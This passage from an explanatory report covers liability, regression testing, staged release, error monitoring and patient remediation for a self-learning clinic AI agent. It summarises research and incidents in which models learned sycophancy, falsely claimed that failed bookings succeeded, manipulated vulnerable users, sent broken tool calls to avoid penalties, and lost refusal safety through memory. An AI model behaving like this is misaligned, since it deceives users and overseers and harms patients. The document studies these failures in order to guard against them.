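| Negligence | Carelessness, and that it caused the damage | The clinic, and perhaps the developer | A competent nurse could have made the same error |
| Strict liability | A defect, and that it caused the damage | The developer | The court finds the agent as safe as the public may expect |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the liability rule requires | The insurer | The liability claim fails |
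| No-fault fund | That the agent's handling caused the injury | All developers, through a levy | The fixed scale pays less than the full loss |

For the clinic agent, strict liability with compulsory insurance seems the best combination that a country could introduce soon. The company that decides how the agent learns would pay for the harm when it learns something wrong, and the insurance would still cover patients if that company went bankrupt. The clinic should remain liable for its own choices, such as giving one nurse 200 messages to check. A fund could cover patients who cannot get compensation from anyone liable, as when a developer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows countries to set up such funds, preferably without using public money.

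## Checking, detecting and undoing what the system has learned

A court can make the developer pay the patient who had the heart attack, but the agent will keep treating chest tightness as asthma until somebody removes the rule. A system that learns on the job can store one misreading and apply it to every similar message, whereas a nurse who misreads a message has made one error. A wrong lesson the system has stored usually looks much like the useful ones.

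### How feedback teaches the wrong lesson

A learning system picks up whatever its feedback rewards, which may not be what the operator wants. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because Twitter users had taught it to post racist abuse. Those users meant harm, but users who don't can also teach a system badly.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update added to the weighted mix of signals OpenAI uses to train its models. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early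 assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. That trial was unlikely to expose the sycophancy, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it.

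Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of the problem about six months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model had to book something, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. The clinic agent could learn the same behavior from patients' ratings, because a patient who is told "You're booked for Friday" can give a good rating before finding out on Friday that there is no appointment.

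In simulated therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The harm would barely show in an average over all users. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would. The GPT-4o update later showed that real users' ratings could also push a model towards bad behaviour.

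Cursor has reported another flaw of this kind in its live training, besides Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. The company used to discard any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to send a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because a model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object. That is plausible for code, but a patient who receives pleasant but wrong advice may never object.

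### Lessons that make an agent less safe

Learning can go wrong even when nobody gives bad feedback. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it *misevolution* when an agent's own learning leads it into harmful behaviour. They tested agents that changed their weights, their memory, the tools they wrote for themselves, or the sequence of steps they followed.

In one experiment, a coding agent repaired software for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When it was given these strategies, with its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

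Another experiment tested seven leading models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model was given a history of past cases and ratings, then a new case in which the highly rated action would do harm. Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in more than 60% of the cases. Without the history, the models took no harmful actions. In one medical case, an agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories by hand to test for this fault, so a clinic should not expect a rate close to 60%.

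A single incident can make a learning agent unsafe. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every tenth round. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Models that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually. A monthly test may therefore be enough for gradual changes in weights, but an operator should test an agent's memory whenever the agent adds a general rule to it.

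Agents can also misapply what they have learned by reusing a tool in the wrong setting. One agent wrote a program that removed names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer records. It later used the program on medical records, but the program left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents reused their own tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

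The remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, the rate of harmful actions in the rating experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to test that rather than rely on the instruction alone.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Suppose physicians have checked 250 prescription renewals and found no errors, and the company then makes the system less cautious. The physicians have now checked a version that no longer handles patients. The clinic agent has this problem every day if it updates its memory each night. Each version handles only 200 messages, so none can reach 250 checked cases.

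Some of the evidence can be carried over. If the old version was right about a message and the new version makes the same decision, the new version is right too. So

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of messages on which the versions differ

The old version made no errors in 250 cases, so its error rate is probably below 1.2%. The clinic can run 3,000 other past messages through both the old and new versions without sending any replies. If their decisions never differ, the versions probably disagree on fewer than 0.1% of such messages, and the new version's error rate is probably below about 1.3%. Software can compare the decisions, so if the versions differ on 60 messages, a nurse reads only those 60.

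This works for decisions such as "routine" or "urgent", which software can compare, but less well for the wording of advice. It also covers only messages like those in the sample. If the new version has learned something false about a rare symptom, 3,000 ordinary messages may not reveal it, so the clinic also needs tests aimed at whatever has changed.

| What changed | What the change can affect | What to retest |
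|---|---|---|
| A note in memory | Any task in which the agent reads the note | Messages the note should cover, similar ones it should not, and forbidden acts |
| Instructions or a skill | Every task that uses them | Past errors in those tasks, conflicts with older instructions, and forbidden acts |
| A tool the agent wrote | Every task that calls the tool | Security flaws, and a new check before use on a different kind of data |
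| Weights | Everything | All tasks, all past errors and forbidden acts, with the old version for comparison |

The false note that a doctor does not work on Fridays would seem correct when checked against the March bookings that prompted it, but a test with a Friday in May would expose the error if somebody checked the leave calendar. Three of the rows include forbidden acts because the coding agent began to accept harmful requests after a change to its memory alone. The clinic should also test updates together before releasing them together, since the parts of the GPT-4o update had each looked harmless.

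### How regulators treat changes

Regulators of medical devices have the same difficulty with evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again. Under a December 2022 law, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

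Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The December 2024 edition gives more detail on what FDA reviewers want to see. The manufacturer should keep test data separate from training data and state beforehand what results each change must achieve. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

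The 2024 text also recommends comparing every new version with both the original device and the latest version. If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could make the device five points worse without failing a test, unless someone also compares the tenth update with the original.

Apple received clearance for one of the first of these plans in July 2023. It covers the Apple Watch feature that uses the pulse sensor to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Innolitics' *Tachogram classification algorithm and confirmation cycle algorithm* reproduces the clearance. Apple may retrain the algorithm on more data, as long as its structure and number of parameters stay the same. It may also adjust how irregular a pulse recording must be to count, how many irregular recordings trigger a warning, and the period in which they must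 occur. It may not change the type of sensor signal, the type of output or the intended use. A retrained version must match the 2023 version at detecting the condition and at avoiding false warnings. Apple must freeze each version before release, so the algorithm does not keep learning while people wear the watch.

Few manufacturers have used such plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The FDA's guidance allows manufacturers to propose updates that software makes automatically, and suggests setting clear boundaries for them.

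The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows something similar for high-risk systems. Such a system needs an assessment before it goes on the market and another after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, a change in a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the developer specified it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if the clinic agent gives inconvenient slots to patients who write through an interpreter, more of them will miss their appointments, and the agent may learn to treat them as unreliable.

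The feedback-loop rule does not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, the second of which contains Article 15. Article 43 comes later in the chapter, but it has little practical effect until there are requirements to assess a system against.

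Both approaches work better for a watch whose threshold may move within a range than for an agent that writes its own notes. The developer cannot list in advance what a nurse's corrections will teach the agent, but it can specify the subjects on which the agent may store lessons and the tests a lesson must pass. A plan for the clinic agent might let it remember doctors' leave and preferred appointment lengths on its own, but require it to send any proposed rule about symptoms to a clinician.

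### Releasing an update in steps

For a lesson that the developer wants to share among 1,000 clinics, a sensible procedure has five steps.

1. Hold the update in a separate copy, so that the live agent does not use it yet.
2. Test the copy on every confirmed past error, with some of the messages reworded so that it cannot pass by remembering the answers.
3. Release it to ten clinics and leave the old version running in the others.
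4. Watch both groups for a period fixed in advance.
5. Release it to 100 clinics and then to all of them, or roll it back.

In a one-day trial at ten clinics, the developer would usually miss a fault that spoils one message in 10,000. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 30,000 messages, which takes 15 days. About three patients would encounter the fault in that time, compared with 20 a day if every clinic had the update. The drawback is that the other 990 clinics wait two weeks for an update that may be good. A note about one doctor's leave doesn't need this wait, and a nurse's approval is enough.

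A developer that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, will find only a version's common faults before the next one replaces it. That may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose users can undo a bad edit, but it would not be for a system that sorts emergencies.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and took about a day to reach everyone. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a *rollback*, a return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or flattery even when users' ratings look good. In some cases it also plans to try new versions first on volunteers, who have the added advantage of having agreed to the risk.

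Restoring old weights may not be enough. If the faulty version wrote notes while it was running, the restored version will read them and may repeat its errors. The operator therefore needs copies of the weights, instructions and memory from the same moment. The operator also has to look for other lessons that the system based on the wrong one, as when Claude explained its falls in Pokémon in a way that fitted its false note about the building. Useful lessons learned since the copies were made can be put back after they pass the tests again. Operators should practise restoring a system before they need to, because someone who has never restored the clinic's diary agent will be slow to do it when it fails.

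### A running count that raises an alarm

Suppose a nurse checks 20 of the agent's bookings each day, chosen at random, and the clinic's error budget allows errors in 5% of them. That is one a day on average. Even an agent that keeps to this rate will make three or more errors in the sample about one day in 13, so a single bad day means little. Several moderately bad days together mean more, and a running count can add them up:

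Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 2)

Here xₜ is the number of errors the nurse finds on day t, and S starts at zero. The clinic subtracts two because it is halfway between one error a day, which the clinic permits, and three, which it wants to detect quickly. S can't fall below zero, so a month with few errors doesn't delay the alarm if a bad week follows. In this example, the alarm goes off when S reaches 4.

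| Day | Errors found | Calculation | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2, raised to zero | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2, raised to zero | 0 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Thursday | 2 | 1 + 2 − 2 | 1 |
| Friday | 3 | 1 + 3 − 2 | 2 |
| Monday | 4 | 2 + 4 − 2 | 4, alarm |

A lower alarm level detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table gives the average times in working days, assuming that errors are independent and that the nurse catches every error in the sample.

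| Alarm level | Time between false alarms at a 5% error rate | Time to detect a rise to 10% | Time to detect a rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 days | 6 days | 2.4 days |
| 3 | 197 days | 10 days | 3.4 days |
| 4 | 785 days | 15 days | 4.4 days |

Raising the level from 2 to 4 cuts false alarms from about five a year to one every three years, but the clinic notices a tripled error rate two days later than it would at 2. The agent handles 40 rescheduling requests a day, so at a 15% error rate instead of 5% it makes four extra errors daily, and the delay leads to about eight more bad bookings. That seems acceptable for bookings. A clinic that wants faster detection without more false alarms can have the nurse check more than 20. When the alarm goes off, the agent should automatically lose the right to move appointments alone while somebody looks for the cause. The clinic should investigate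 the first irreversible error instead of waiting for a count to build up.

The error count must come from a source that the agent does not learn from. If the agent has learned to report bookings that it never made, patients' ratings will rise as its work gets worse, and no one will complain until patients arrive for their appointments. The nurse therefore has to compare the agent's messages with the appointment diary.

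### Reporting errors without blame

Hospitals learn from their mistakes partly through *morbidity and mortality conferences*, regular meetings where a department's doctors review recent deaths and complications and ask how each one happened. The meetings work only if the people who know what went wrong are willing to tell the others, so most US states give such reviews some protection from use in lawsuits.

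The clinic could hold a similar meeting about its agent. Staff would establish what the agent learned, which correction it learned this from, which test should have caught it, and who else received the same error. If a nurse approved a dangerous message after three seconds, the clinic needs to know that 60 more were waiting, but the nurse will not say so if they expect a warning for it. The clinic should therefore protect staff who report honest errors and near misses, but not staff who falsify records.

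The same principle applies to the agent's training. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, users gave the model bad ratings for admitting an error, and it learned to hide errors. The clinic should therefore record "I could not make this booking" as a failed booking but never as a bad reply, so that the agent does not learn to hide the failures a supervisor most needs to know about.

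Some AI companies now publish accounts of their failures. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one that followed to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the longer statement, OpenAI describes how it overruled its own testers, calls this a mistake and blames no individual. Other developers who train on users' ratings can learn from it. But a company that investigates itself also chooses what to publish and when, and the Philadelphia police did not hear about the false tip for more than eleven weeks.

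The AI Act will make some reports compulsory. According to the recital on AI Act Explorer, developers should report serious incidents to the authorities, such as those causing death or serious damage to health, property or the environment. Monitoring after release should also help to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. If the agent marked a message about chest pain as routine and a nurse caught the mistake in time, that would probably not count as a serious incident. Developers should still share such cases with the clinics that use the same agent, because they reveal, before anyone is harmed, that the agent has learned something wrong.

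### Repairing the harm to people

ChatGPT flattered its users less after OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, but a user who had quit a job with the withdrawn version's encouragement would still have been out of work. OpenAI's account describes the restoration in detail but does not mention any attempt to find people who had acted on the withdrawn version's advice.

Suppose the asthma rule reaches 1,000 clinics and causes 20 errors a day for three days before somebody stops it. The rollback protects patients who write from the fourth day on, but it doesn't help the 60 who have already received a wrong answer, some of whom may still need urgent treatment. Nurses should start phoning them within the hour, without waiting for anyone to work out how the agent learned the rule. Each patient should hear what went wrong, what to do now and how to claim compensation. The developer should put one person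 in charge of fixing the system and another in charge of helping the patients, because the engineers will finish long before the nurses have reached everyone.

The developer needs to look for those patients, not just wait for complaints. If the agent keeps its lessons as notes, the developer should be able to find in its log every message for which it read the faulty note. If the lesson is in the weights, the developer can run the three days' messages through both the faulty version and the restored one, and call the patients for whom the decisions differ. This requires a copy of the faulty version, so the developer should store that version offline rather than delete it while rushing to remove the fault.
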